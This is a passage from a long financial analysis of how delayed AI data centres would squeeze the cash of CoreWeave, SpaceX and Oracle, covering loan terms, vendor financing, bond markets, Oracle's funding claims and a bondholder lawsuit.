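(For January and February, the lenders scale up the one or two months available. In July and August, the parent's money from May and June still counts, so the subsidiary passes without any more.)

The chip supplier loses nothing, because the neocloud used the lenders' money to pay for the chips when they arrived. The landlord still collects its rent. The customer gets no computing and owes nothing. The parent company has to put in $102 million a month for six months, or $612 million in all. If it can't pay January's $102 million, the subsidiary fails its first check in February and the loan could go into default.

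By the end of June, rent and loan payments have used about $380 million of the parent's money. Although the site starts running in July, the rest of the money runs out in September unless the subsidiary draws on its reserve. The customer has received its July bill by then but doesn't have to pay it until about July 2028. If the site had opened on time, the first payment would have arrived in January 2028.

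The parent would therefore have had to cover most of 2027's bills anyway. The faulty cooling begins in early 2027, but it could hurt the company most in the first half of 2028. The shortfall is larger then because the neocloud doesn't receive $720 million it had expected, and it still owes about $84 million a month in rent and loan payments.

In this example, a parent with enough cash can keep the loan out of default throughout. The limit on new money starts on 28 October, and by then the subsidiary passes the check on its own. If the limit had applied from the start, the parent could have rescued the loan in February, March and April but not in May. The lenders could then have demanded the whole $2.6 billion, four months after the planned opening.

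Lenders would probably negotiate rather than seize a data centre with faulty cooling, because seizing it wouldn't get them their money back quickly. CoreWeave's lenders have already agreed to change their terms once.

The customer could make things much worse by cancelling. CoreWeave removed the details of OpenAI's order from the public version of the amendment, so outsiders don't know what deadlines apply to that order. If the landlord had caused the delay instead, the neocloud would have saved $120 million in rent, and the landlord would have had to pay its own bank without that income.

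### Ways to move the burden

The companies can agree in advance that someone other than the cloud company will bear the cost of holding the equipment. Most of these arrangements only shift the need for cash to someone else, but a few also reduce it.

Vendor financing can reduce the industry's total need for cash or move that need from one company to another. CoreWeave owed equipment makers $3.8 billion at the end of 2025, under agreements that mostly run for one to three years. If a server sells for $4 million and costs the supplier $1.5 million to make, a supplier that waits for payment has to finance only the $1.5 million. The other $2.5 million is profit that it collects later, and nobody has to borrow it unless the supplier has already promised it to someone else. A high-margin chip designer can therefore reduce the total need for cash by giving credit, while a low-margin server maker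 that does so mostly takes on the need itself.

When customers prepay, they take on the burden of financing the equipment. This reduces borrowing if they have spare cash, but the equipment still ties up the same amount of money. CoreWeave had $8.2 billion of deferred revenue at the end of 2025, mostly money that customers had paid for computing it hadn't yet delivered.

Prepayments don't always help with a delay, though. Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius about $7 billion upfront, or 40% of the contract, but only as Nebius deploys the GPUs and makes them available. If a batch is held up in commissioning, the prepayment for it will probably be late too. CoreWeave also warns that it may have to refund prepayments if customers cancel over poor service. It treats one customer's $230 million deposit as debt because either side can end the agreement, and CoreWeave would then have to repay the unused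 money plus a 12% annual return. A cloud company that gives a customer a year to pay is in effect lending to that customer.

Customers can also supply the hardware, leaving the cloud company to provide only the building, power and staff. At a one-gigawatt site, this would shift $26.8 billion of Bernstein's $39.5 billion from the cloud company to the customer. If the site is late and the chips can't be used elsewhere, the total stays the same, but the customer owns the idle chips. A customer with several sites can reduce the idle time by sending its chips to whichever site opens first.

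Another option is for a separate company to buy the chips with investors' money and lease them out. The investors' fees and profit raise the total cost a little. The lease determines whether the user of the chips bears the cost of a delay. If rent starts on delivery and the user has to pay even when nothing works, it's no better off than if it had borrowed to buy the chips.

A guarantee transfers risk before any cash changes hands. Google has promised to back Anthropic's leases on data centres in Kentucky, according to *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* (Brinsa, 2026). Brinsa argues that such promises resemble insurance at first but come to resemble ownership if AI revenue arrives late, because the guarantor can also gain rights to the computing capacity.

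### Suppliers and customers that fund one another

Sacra's *Nvidia Backs CoreWeave 5GW Buildout* reports that Nvidia bought $2 billion of new CoreWeave shares in January 2026. CoreWeave is a large buyer of Nvidia's chips, so some of that money probably went back to Nvidia. Critics call this circular financing and worry that a supplier can make demand look stronger than it is by funding its customers' purchases.

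The annual report describes a smaller circular arrangement. CoreWeave lent money at 13% to a company that is building it a data centre. The builder used part of the loan to buy infrastructure that CoreWeave already owned, and CoreWeave is now paying for that infrastructure over 14 years at an implied interest rate of 15%.

These deals pay for little of the industry's growth. Nvidia's $2 billion is about 5% of what CoreWeave planned to spend in 2026, and most of the rest has to come from lenders and customers.

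There is also a good argument for letting suppliers help finance the machines. Somebody has to fund them until they bring in revenue, and a chip designer with large profits can do that more cheaply than a neocloud that borrows at 9%. The chip designer also knows the equipment better than a bank does and can more easily find another user for it.

The argument is convincing for a delay of a few months at a site with a financially sound customer, but it fails if the customer never earns enough to pay. The supplier then loses both its investment and its future sales, as the telecoms equipment makers Lucent and Nortel did after 2000, when customers they had lent to went bankrupt.

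Banks and bond investors can also be exposed to a delay without noticing. Two loans for different buildings may look unrelated but depend on the same AI developer's payments. Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, calls this danger "different deals, same customer". If that developer pays late, both loans are in trouble.

The best evidence that the industry could absorb such losses comes from Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su, who mapped what the companies owed one another in mid-2026. According to *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread across companies* (Nordqvist, 2026), they found substantial equity behind the existing commitments, so shareholders would lose a good deal of money before lenders lost any. But when they modelled further construction, with debt paying for nearly 60% of it, they found that the industry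 would rely more heavily on borrowed money.

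## Which companies run short first

A company with a late data centre can wait as long as it has other income, savings or a patient lender. Neoclouds usually have little of any of these, so they are likely to run short first. CoreWeave is the best-documented case, but a small private neocloud with a single unfinished site would probably run out of money sooner and with little public attention.

The table lists some companies in rough order of how long they could wait, starting with the longest.

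| Company | Money it can draw on | What it has to pay for in 2027 | Credit standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | About $710bn a year from operations | $890–1,170bn of capital expenditure | Investment grade |
| Anthropic | $81bn from selling shares in November | Computing, much of it rented | Broadcom backs a $36bn chip lease |
| SpaceX | $44bn for chips, plus income from Starlink and rocket launches | About $395bn, if it opens 10 GW at Bernstein's price | Investment grade, according to Musk |
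| Oracle | Income from business software | Data centres, on top of heavy existing debt | Its 2055 bonds traded at 77 cents on the dollar in September |
| CoreWeave | $5.5bn of cash at the end of June, plus customer prepayments | About $46bn of new spending and $11bn of debt repayments | Junk |

The four largest companies can pay for most of their construction from operations and borrow the rest cheaply. Anthropic rents much of its computing, so a late site slows its growth more than it reduces its cash. Lenders have been more cautious about its credit. *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Leasing Deal with Private Credit Players* (Miller, 2026) reports that the chip designer Broadcom backed a summer 2026 deal in which investors financed $36 billion of chips for Anthropic to lease. SpaceX's place in the table is a guess, because its needs depend on how much of its enormous building plan it carries out.

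Analysts on average expect CoreWeave to spend about $46 billion in 2027 and to use more than $27 billion of cash, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). That implies its operations will bring in up to $19 billion. CoreWeave also has to repay $10.97 billion of debt that year, according to its latest quarterly report, cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (2026). Forecasts of cash use normally leave out debt repayments, so CoreWeave probably needs to raise about $38 billion, or more than $3 billion a month. The cash it held in June would last less than two months at that rate.

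Most of that $38 billion is for growth. If CoreWeave stopped buying equipment, the $19 billion from operations would cover its debt repayments and leave $8 billion. The surplus would be smaller in practice, because some of the $19 billion is presumably prepayments from customers who expect new equipment in return. CoreWeave also can't stop buying immediately, since it has signed contracts to deliver computing capacity it hasn't built yet. But its existing sites will keep earning while the new ones are late, which isn't true of a neocloud with only one site.

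### CoreWeave's bad October

On Tuesday 13 October, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya posted a chart on X of the yield on $1.25 billion of CoreWeave's bonds, to which Musk replied "Yikes". The yield had briefly passed 15%, according to *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns* (Deutscher, 2026).

A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer would earn at today's price if the company paid everything it owed. The yield rises when investors sell and the price falls. CoreWeave had sold $2.75 billion of unsecured notes in April that pay 9.75%, according to its law firm, Kirkland & Ellis (2026). Six months later, investors wanted a yield about 50% higher to hold its debt. The interest on the bonds CoreWeave had already sold was fixed, but new borrowing would have been much more expensive. At 15%, borrowing another $5 billion would cost $750 million a year in interest.

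The chart spread quickly, and on Wednesday CoreWeave's shares fell more than 15.5%. Three other companies that rent out data centres or computing, DigitalOcean, TeraWulf and Hut 8, each lost more than 10%. Oracle fell 8.8%. Dell fell 11.3% and the chipmaker AMD fell 5.7%, since both sell to neoclouds. Wheatley (2026) reported in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* that by 10 November, CoreWeave had lost more than 40% of its value in a month, and some of its bonds had yielded over 16%.

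Investors were worried about how quickly CoreWeave had borrowed, although it hadn't missed a payment and everything in the chart was already public. In four years, it had grown from three data centres to 51, mostly on credit. Its debt rose from $35.6 billion at the end of June to about $46.9 billion at the end of September, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Osmonbekov and Dina, 2026). Other reports put the total anywhere from $42.7 billion to $50 billion, presumably because they count different things. The amount due in 2027 also rose by nearly $4.8 billion in those three months.

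Credit default swaps on CoreWeave's debt, which insure lenders against default, reached a record price. Osmonbekov reported that this price implied a more than 60% chance of CoreWeave defaulting within five years. If the risk is the same every year, that is roughly a 20% chance by the end of 2027. The actual risk was probably lower, because sellers of this insurance charge extra for taking the risk. Traders therefore saw a serious risk of default but still thought CoreWeave would most likely get through 2027.

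Mike Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, told employees in a memo that the market sometimes "misunderstands and acts irrationally". He said the company's backlog, the revenue it has under contract but not yet earned, was more than enough to support its debts. The backlog grew from $104 billion in June to $132.5 billion by the end of September, nearly three times the debt. Much of it comes from Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI.

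Intrator's answer is reasonable if CoreWeave delivers on time. But CoreWeave has to pay for rent, power and a great deal of new equipment before it can collect all the revenue in its backlog. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) pointed out in *CoreWeave* that, in the company's filed contracts, the customer's duty to pay also depends on CoreWeave delivering the service. A large backlog reassures lenders who fear weak demand, but it won't produce cash from a site that is failing its tests.

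### How CoreWeave plans to pay for 2027

On 10 November, CoreWeave said it would stop selling unsecured debt at current yields through 2027. It expects most of its money to come from customers' prepayments, loans tied to particular contracts, credit from suppliers and its own cash flow. Dina reports that CoreWeave plans to raise less than $5 billion of new debt at the parent company, whose subsidiaries hold the customer contracts.

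CoreWeave now says it can do without selling unsecured and convertible notes through the parent, which would be a big change. (Convertible notes are debt that investors can exchange for shares.) CoreWeave's debt grew by $25.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and Cape Fear Advisors calculates that these notes made up $14.5 billion of the increase, or more than half.

Loans tied to contracts can replace some of it. Each customer's payments go to that deal's lenders first, and the parent has to fund whatever the loan doesn't cover. CoreWeave says these loans can finance 70% to 100% of the equipment. On $46 billion of spending, the parent's share would be $13.8 billion at 70% and $4.6 billion at 90%, so how much it has to fund depends heavily on the quality of its next few customers.

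The parent also has older debts to pay. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that 43–62% of the principal due in 2027, or $4.7–6.8 billion, falls outside the contract loans. At the end of September, the parent had also guaranteed about 70% of the money owed on the contract loans. If a site with a guaranteed loan is late and brings in no money, the parent has to support that loan while paying for the next site.

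CoreWeave had some good news in December. It arranged a six-year loan of $4.35 billion to buy Nvidia chips for its contract with Meta, and investors offered more than $10 billion, 金融界 reported. The interest rate is 3 percentage points above SOFR, a quarter of a point less than in the first discussions. Fitch expects to rate the loan A-minus, although it rates CoreWeave itself as junk, along with Moody's and S&P. (金融界 says the loan stays off CoreWeave's balance sheet. Cape Fear Advisors, which read the prospectus, says the lenders can't pursue the parent for it but CoreWeave still has to report the debt.)

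On 7 December, CoreWeave announced that this loan was part of a package worth more than $9.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays*, broke it down:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Loan for the Meta contract | $4.35bn |
| Shares and warrants for the trading firm Jane Street | $3bn |
| Shares sold on the stock market | about $0.65bn |
| Prepayment from a new customer | more than $1.5bn |

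Jane Street, a CoreWeave customer, agreed to pay $60 for each CoreWeave share when the market price was about $48. Each share comes with a warrant, a right to buy another share at $95 until December 2031. Cape Fear Advisors values the warrant at $18 to $32, so Jane Street is paying about $28 to $42 for the share itself, which is below the market price. CoreWeave could raise the money, but probably at considerable expense to its existing shareholders.

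If CoreWeave spends $46 billion in 2027 and all its new equipment starts late, each month of delay would tie up $3.8 billion, and the $9.5 billion package would last two and a half months. The $9 billion of customer prepayments that CoreWeave expects by February would last about as long, but the company has probably already planned to spend some of that money on equipment.

### Did lenders stop lending to neoclouds?

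On 25 October, eleven days after CoreWeave's shares fell, Musk again replied to Palihapitiya, who had argued that neoclouds were badly funded and organised. Musk agreed, writing that in the past few weeks debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. He predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" for more than 200 neoclouds and added, "Some will make it through, but not many," according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk predicts mass extinction for AI cloud companies*.

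CoreWeave is a good test of the claim because it has almost no other business. It had borrowed easily earlier in the year.

| 2026 | What CoreWeave borrowed | Cost | What the lenders relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | $8.5bn loan | SOFR plus 2.25 points | Chips and contracts with Meta |
| April | $2.75bn of notes | 9.75% | CoreWeave's own credit |
| August | $2.6bn loan | SOFR plus 5.5 points | Chips, customer contracts and CoreWeave's guarantee |
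| September | $4.2bn of convertible notes | Not comparable, because holders can take shares | CoreWeave's own credit and its share price |
| December | $4.35bn loan | SOFR plus 3 points | Chips and a contract with Meta |

CoreWeave also took out a $3.1 billion term loan in the spring, according to its *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand*. The August loan illustrates how relaxed lenders still were that summer. It runs for about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average only three, according to *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). To repay the loan in full, CoreWeave may then have to find new customers for three-year-old chips.

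After October, CoreWeave could no longer sell unsecured notes at a price it was willing to pay, so Musk was right about that kind of borrowing. But he was wrong if he meant that every neocloud had lost access to credit, since investors offered CoreWeave more than twice what it asked for in December. They charged more for the risk, at 0.75 percentage points above the March loan, which also relied on Meta. The increase adds about $33 million a year on the full amount.

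The December lenders were counting on Meta's income, most of which comes from advertising. So Musk's rule that a borrower needs revenue from outside AI data centres nearly holds, but the revenue can be the customer's rather than the borrower's. A neocloud that rents chips to small start-ups has no customer with that kind of income, and CoreWeave's loan doesn't show that such a company could get one. CoreWeave made much the same distinction when it told Osmonbekov that lenders treat speculative capacity differently from capacity with creditworthy customers.

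Other signs suggest that smaller companies are struggling. Apollo's Torsten Slok told CNBC in October that AI faced a "shortage of capital" because it was competing with governments for investors' money. Neoclouds also compete with hyperscalers, whose bonds are much safer. But neither point shows that lending to neoclouds had almost stopped, and Musk gave no figures.

On 14 October, the day CoreWeave's shares plunged, the research firm Gartner forecast that over 80% of neoclouds would stop operating independently by 2030. Osmonbekov shortens this to "stop operating", which sounds much worse. A neocloud that a rival buys is no longer independent, but its data centres may keep running and its lenders may be repaid in full.

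If there are about 200 neoclouds, Gartner's forecast implies that fewer than 40 will remain independent. That is close to Musk's prediction in scale, but it gives them three more years and attributes the losses to different causes, namely rising costs and business models that are too similar. Those problems could ruin a neocloud even if it opened every site on time and could still borrow easily. The forecast suggests that consolidation is likely, but it is little evidence of a cash shortage in 2027.

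### SpaceX's own borrowing

In the same October post, Musk said that SpaceX had closed $40 billion of debt for GPUs, but the deal had not yet closed. TechSpot cited a Bloomberg report that bankers were still discussing the price, and Miller wrote, based on SpaceX's filing the next day, that the deal should close by the end of the year. Apollo and Goldman Sachs, which arranged the deal, priced the notes on 20 November and raised the total to about $44 billion because investors wanted more than was on offer, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo, Goldman Sachs Price Approximately $44 Billion in SpaceX GPU Notes* (2026). A week later, Udinmwen reported in *SpaceX turns to Apollo and Goldman Sachs for record Nvidia GPU financing* (2026) that the deal had closed.

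The later date may explain why Goldman's count of AI debt in November seemed to leave SpaceX out. It also means Musk warned the industry about a cash shortage one day after his own company had lined up $44 billion. On a Friday when Nvidia's shares fell 14%, investors had ordered more than they could get, so a borrower they trusted could still raise money.

Under the deal, Apollo buys Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and leases them to SpaceX for a little over five years. Each payment is 5% of a batch's cost plus interest on the unpaid balance. Payments are presumably quarterly, since twenty of them would then repay the whole cost in five years. On $44 billion, that comes to $2.2 billion a quarter before interest, or about $2.9 billion with interest at an assumed rate of 6%.

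EconoTimes reports that the leases should start when the equipment arrives in the first half of 2027. If rent is due from delivery, SpaceX must pay it even while the chips wait for power or fail their tests. A three-month delay to all the chips would then mean nearly $3 billion in rent before they earned anything. Musk also described the borrowing as "primarily callable", according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Closed $40 Billion in GPU Debt Financing* (2026), which means SpaceX can repay most of it early. He expects to do so, according to Wheatley's *Elon Musk predicts neocloud shakeout as credit for AI infrastructure dries up* (2026). Early repayment would save interest but use up cash that SpaceX might need for building.

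SpaceX will need much more money than this. At Bernstein's price for the computing equipment alone, $44 billion buys about 1.6 GW of capacity. SpaceX plans to open about 13 GW in 2027, which would require around $350 billion of chips and related equipment, or over $500 billion with the sites included. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs* reports that the company already faced up to $40 billion of extra capital spending in the fourth quarter of 2026, though that may include some of the same chips. Unless customers pay for much of the equipment in advance, SpaceX will have to borrow repeatedly or open far less capacity than it plans.

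### What Musk stands to gain or lose

A shortage could hurt SpaceX badly as a borrower. Lenders would favor it over the neoclouds because of its credit rating and its income from Starlink, but few companies would need to borrow as much. If lenders took Musk's warning seriously and raised everyone's interest rates by one percentage point, $300 billion of new debt would cost SpaceX an extra $3 billion a year.

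SpaceX could do well as a buyer. Neoclouds that ran out of money would cancel orders, sell chips cheaply and give up sites that already had power. Nvidia and the server makers would be eager to find another customer for the canceled orders. Musk said that SpaceX had no intention of buying neoclouds, but it could take over their chips, orders and sites without buying the companies.

SpaceX also rents out chips, as MarketWatch's *Musk says SpaceX landed a $40 billion debt deal* (2026) pointed out, so it competes directly with the companies Musk predicted would fail. If rivals' sites opened late or never opened, customers would have fewer alternatives and SpaceX could charge more, especially if its own sites opened on time, as Musk presumably expects. A customer choosing between SpaceX and a neocloud might also hesitate to sign a five-year contract with a company that Musk has just said will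 probably fail.

These interests matter most for his claim about lenders, because he gave no evidence for it. He was unusually well placed to know, since SpaceX had been negotiating with lenders for weeks. But he also had a commercial reason to make neoclouds sound doomed, and in the same post he described his own deal as closed when it wasn't. The December loan to CoreWeave is better evidence about lenders than Musk's statements.

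Readers don't have to trust Musk to assess his November claim that a few months' delay would require hundreds of billions of dollars, because the arithmetic is the same whether or not he profits from it.

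## Oracle's claim to be fully funded

Oracle says it has raised all the money it needs for its contract with OpenAI. If so, at least one heavily indebted company should avoid the cash shortage Musk predicted for 2027. Oracle published its statement on 20 November 2026, the day before Musk's post, so it wasn't answering him. Coverage such as IBTimes UK's linked the two afterwards.

Oracle was responding to news stories it expected to appear, and said any reports contradicting it would be "incorrect and wrong". It didn't say which reports it meant, but it mentioned private talks with suppliers and insisted that the contract didn't depend on them. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) notes that Oracle posted the statement on X at 4:01 pm in New York, a minute after the stock market closed. Oracle's shares rose as much as 3.3% in after-hours trading.

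Oracle made four main claims:

- It has secured all the funding it needs to fulfil the OpenAI contract.
- The financing it described to investors in October, including credit from suppliers, is in place. Any further talks with suppliers only give it more options.
- Its campus in Abilene, Texas, is nearly complete, and the next one, in Shackelford County, has all its permits.
- Its free cash flow will turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 and exceed $30 billion in fiscal 2029. From then on, it expects to pay for its own growth.

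Oracle's fiscal year ends on 31 May, so the second half of fiscal 2028 starts in December 2027. By its own forecast, then, Oracle will probably spend more cash than it brings in for most of 2027. When it calls itself fully funded, it means it has already arranged the money to cover the difference.

Oracle also described itself as the first hyperscaler to be fully funded for this investment cycle. That is an odd boast, since Microsoft covered its third-quarter spending from operations and had no need to announce that it was funded.

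### How Oracle raised the money

Bondholders suing Oracle say its OpenAI contract is worth $300 billion over five years (Ehsan, 2026, *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk*). In July 2025, OpenAI said it and Oracle planned 4.5 GW of new American capacity in addition to Abilene. If the $300 billion pays for those 4.5 GW, OpenAI will pay about $13 billion per gigawatt per year, within the range neoclouds charge on long contracts.

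At Bernstein's October prices, the computing equipment for 4.5 GW would cost about $120 billion. Land, buildings, power and cooling would cost another $57 billion. But Oracle leases many of its sites, so landlords pay much of that and charge Oracle rent.

Oracle has raised money for this and its other AI contracts in several rounds.

| Date | What Oracle did | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Sold notes | $18bn |
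| 1 February 2026 | Announced its fundraising plan for all of 2026 | $45–50bn |
| February 2026 | Sold notes | $25bn |
| February 2026 | Sold preferred shares that convert into ordinary ones | $5bn |
| June 2026 | Announced its fundraising plan for fiscal 2027 | $40bn |
| June to August 2026 | Sold new shares gradually on the stock market | $20bn |
| 28 October 2026 | Capped further fundraising through fiscal 2030 | $20bn |
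| 2 November 2026 | Launched a sale of shares and notes | $20bn |

Oracle announced the cap at an investor day in Las Vegas, after its shares had lost half their value (Ehsan, 2026, *Oracle Just Promised $30 Billion in Free Cash Flow*). Half of the $20 billion was to come from shares and half from debt. Investors liked the promise, and the shares closed up 10.7% that day. Five days later, Oracle launched a sale that used the whole allowance, and by that evening the shares were 17.5% below their investor-day close (Ehsan, 2026, *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit*).

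The sale was less surprising than the fall in the share price suggests. In June, Oracle had told investors that it would raise $40 billion in fiscal 2027, including the $20 billion of shares it was already planning to sell gradually, according to Outlook Business' *Oracle forecasts $95 bn in capex for FY27*. The November sale supplied the other $20 billion. In October, Oracle added a promise that nothing more would follow until the middle of 2030. Hilary Maxson, its chief financial officer, called the $20 billion "the final amount needed to fund the remainder of this cycle."

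Oracle has underestimated its needs before, though. In February, Oracle (2026) said it expected to raise $45–50 billion during the calendar year. By November, it had raised about $70 billion. In March, Oracle repeated its forecast of $50 billion in capital expenditure for the fiscal year ending in May, but it spent $55.7 billion. It has signed large new contracts since February, which explains some of the increase. But it could sign more before 2030, and some of those customers may expect Oracle to buy the chips.

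EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026) reports that Oracle's November sale raised a net $9.9 billion from 86.2 million shares, sold at $116 each, and about $10 billion from notes. Oracle can spend this money on almost anything, including dividends, acquisitions and repaying debt, and the filings don't reserve it for OpenAI's data centres. That is normal for a large company, but it means Oracle's other spending can use up the money it says is enough for OpenAI.

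### Suppliers and customers who pay

The $20 billion cap covers only money from the capital markets. Oracle also relies on credit from suppliers, advance payments from customers, and customers who bring their own chips.

Oracle gave no figure for the vendor financing in its November statement, so readers can't tell how much of the plan depends on it. Oracle has some experience with this kind of credit. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Oracle (2026) recorded a net $3.3 billion of short-term financing tied to capital expenditure, and $5.3 billion of capital expenditure it hadn't yet paid for at the end of the year.

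Supplier credit can also make free cash flow look better than it is. Under American accounting rules, a company that buys equipment on long credit from the seller generally records the later payments as debt repayment, not capital expenditure, so free cash flow excludes them. If Oracle buys a lot of chips this way, it could report positive free cash flow in early 2028 while still paying suppliers for chips delivered in 2027.

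In June, Oracle said that prepaid and customer-supplied hardware in its large AI contracts had reached $75 billion. At Bernstein's estimated price for Nvidia's newest system, that would buy the computing equipment for about 2.8 GW of data center capacity.

Most of this relief probably applies to customers other than OpenAI. Oracle said the arrangements accounted for most of the growth in its contracted revenue in the two quarters from December 2025 to May 2026, well after it signed the $300 billion contract. OpenAI may have agreed to similar terms since then, but Oracle hasn't said so in these announcements. So the $75 billion is better evidence that Oracle can afford its newer contracts than that it can afford OpenAI's.

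In September, Oracle (2026) reported $23 billion of operating cash flow for the three months to August, more than its revenue of $19.3 billion. Operating cash flow is normally lower than revenue because a company has to pay its staff and other costs. AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings* attributes the record cash flow partly to customer prepayments.

The size of the prepayments can be estimated from Oracle's operating cash flow, which rose 184% from a year before and so must have been about $8.1 billion then. If the ordinary part had grown by 30%, as revenue did, it would have reached about $10.5 billion. That leaves $12.5 billion for prepayments and anything else unusual. Oracle's free cash flow for the quarter was minus $5.4 billion, and without that $12.5 billion it would have been about minus $18 billion.

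Oracle can spend this money, so it helps with a cash shortage, but Oracle can't collect the same payment again when the computing is ready.

### Abilene and Shackelford

The Abilene campus is nearly complete and already has a customer in OpenAI, which Oracle says trained its Astra model there. This makes it about as safe as an AI data centre gets. OpenAI expected its partnership with Oracle to have more than 5 GW under development, including Abilene, with over 2 million chips.

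In March, The Information reported that Microsoft was in advanced talks to lease hundreds of megawatts at the Abilene campus, where Oracle already has space, after Oracle passed up the opportunity. Turning down the extra space reduced what Oracle would have to spend. Microsoft's interest is evidence of strong demand for finished sites, but Oracle's decision suggests that it had reached some limit on what it wanted to pay for or could use.

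Shackelford matters more for Musk's argument. Oracle also said that the handover of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks in Shackelford's data halls was on track for the coming weeks, so at least some of the halls must be close to ready. This is stronger evidence of progress than permits alone, because construction takes so long.

If the first racks arrived in December 2026 and took the usual six months to set up, they would start earning revenue around June 2027. Any trouble with the power, cooling or network would delay this. Oracle's announcement is therefore a sign of progress, and it also marks the start of the period Musk was worried about.

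Whatever is wrong with its finances, Oracle has shown that it can open large data centres. It delivered 850 megawatts of capacity in the three months to August, almost three times as much as in the previous quarter, and had handed over more than 300,000 GPUs to its AI customers since the end of May.

### Project Jupiter

The clearest example of a site in trouble is Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus that Oracle has agreed to lease. The banks that lent its developers $18 billion planned to sell much of the debt to other investors, but by September the sale had stalled. The banks were quoting the loans at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to 金融界's *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现* (2026), which relays Financial Times reporting.

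At those prices, the banks would lose $1.6–2 billion if they sold all the loans. As with Oracle's bonds, part of the discount may come from lenders wanting higher interest rates, not from fear that the project will fail. But banks that can't sell old Oracle-related loans have less room to make new ones, and 金融界 says the banks were holding more of this debt than they had planned.

Four days after that story, news broke of Oracle's notice to the developer about delaying its payments. The notice didn't cancel the lease, but it cited force majeure, a legal term for events outside a company's control that can excuse it from an obligation. Peck attributes the notice to several setbacks, including the New Mexico land commissioner's rejection of part of the plans during the summer.

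Oracle says the project remains on schedule. That is hard to reconcile with the notice, unless Oracle was only protecting itself in case things got worse. Analysts at RBC Capital Markets thought Oracle's view of the risk had changed enough "to warrant legal cover". The price of credit default swaps on Oracle's debt rose the same day.

Jupiter is stronger evidence of financial trouble at the landlord than at Oracle. If the site is late and the notice holds up, Oracle won't have to pay rent for a building it can't use. Johnathan Owen, a portfolio manager at TwentyFour Asset Management, told Peck that a company doesn't want to make lease payments on a project that doesn't exist yet. Oracle can also wait to buy the chips.

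But Oracle can't bill anyone for computing at a site that hasn't opened. Oracle warns in its annual report that the companies building its data centres may fail to get financing, which could delay the space or make it more expensive. It can only promise that its own money is in place, and a leased site also depends on the landlord's funding. Investors' reluctance to buy Jupiter's loans may make it harder for the next landlord to borrow.

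### What OpenAI owes Oracle

Oracle's claim is about the money it needs to deliver computing to OpenAI and doesn't cover whether OpenAI can pay for that computing. OpenAI's ability to pay matters because Oracle plans to use each year's income to pay for the next year's construction.

At the end of August 2026, Oracle had $664 billion of remaining performance obligations, which are contracted revenue for services it hasn't yet delivered. It hasn't said how much of this comes from OpenAI. The bondholders allege that OpenAI accounted for about $300 billion of the $455.3 billion total a year earlier, or roughly two-thirds. If OpenAI's portion is still $300 billion, it now makes up about 45% of the total. Oracle's other large cloud customers include Meta, Nvidia, AMD, TikTok and Musk's xAI.

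An internal OpenAI presentation from July projected a total free cash flow of minus $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to 金融界. That shortfall is nearly as large as its whole contract with Oracle. OpenAI will have to raise most of the money from investors, so a shortage of financing could hurt Oracle's largest customer even if Oracle itself never borrows again.

Oracle discusses this risk more openly in its annual report than in its statement. It warns that if a key customer can't pay, it could be "locked into multi-year commitments" for data centres it doesn't need, along with the debt that paid for them. It also says that its data-centre leases typically don't match its customer contracts in length or price, and that prepayments and credit checks reduce the risk but can't remove it. Companies have to list even unlikely risks in these reports, so the warning isn't a forecast, but it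 shows that Oracle had considered the problem its critics raise.

Once OpenAI's contract with Oracle reaches $60 billion a year, paying three months late would hold back $15 billion. Oracle normally gives customers 30 days to pay, though it allows exceptions. If OpenAI has about a year to pay, as it apparently does at CoreWeave, Oracle has presumably allowed for the longer wait in its plan.

### The bondholders' lawsuit

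Investors who bought Oracle's notes in September 2025, including the Ohio Carpenters' Pension Plan, sued on 14 January 2026. They say Oracle hid how much it depended on OpenAI and how much more it planned to borrow. Ehsan reports that Justice Andrew Borrok of the New York State Supreme Court refused to dismiss the case on 2 December. The ruling does not decide whether the claims are true.

Oracle sold $18 billion of notes in that offering. Oracle warned in the prospectus that it "may incur additional indebtedness in the future." The bondholders argue that "may" was misleading because Oracle was already planning to borrow more. They say that about seven weeks later Oracle obtained $38 billion of loans for data centres in Texas and Wisconsin that support the OpenAI contract.

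They also say that Oracle signed the contract about two weeks before the sale, which doesn't quite fit their other figures. The sale's prospectus supplement is dated 24 September, so a contract signed two weeks earlier couldn't have been part of the revenue under contract at the end of August. Perhaps Oracle signed earlier and the contract became public in September. The difference could matter in court, but either way Oracle knew about the contract when it sold the notes.

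Judge Borrok reportedly wrote that Oracle "could not speak a half-truth" by attributing the jump in contracted revenue to "certain significant cloud contracts". The bondholders are suing under the Securities Act of 1933, so they generally need to show only that the offering documents contained an important misstatement or omission, not that Oracle meant to deceive anyone.

The case is weak evidence of whether Oracle has enough money now. It concerns documents from 2025, and by late 2026 every bond investor knew about OpenAI. Oracle's shares fell only 1.9% on the day of the ruling. Oracle could eventually have to pay damages, but the bondholders haven't named a sum, and 16 underwriting banks are also defendants.

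The next stage may be more useful to outsiders because the two sides will exchange documents, and details of the OpenAI contract could become public. Those details might include what happens if Oracle is late, which would help show how much a delay could cost the company.

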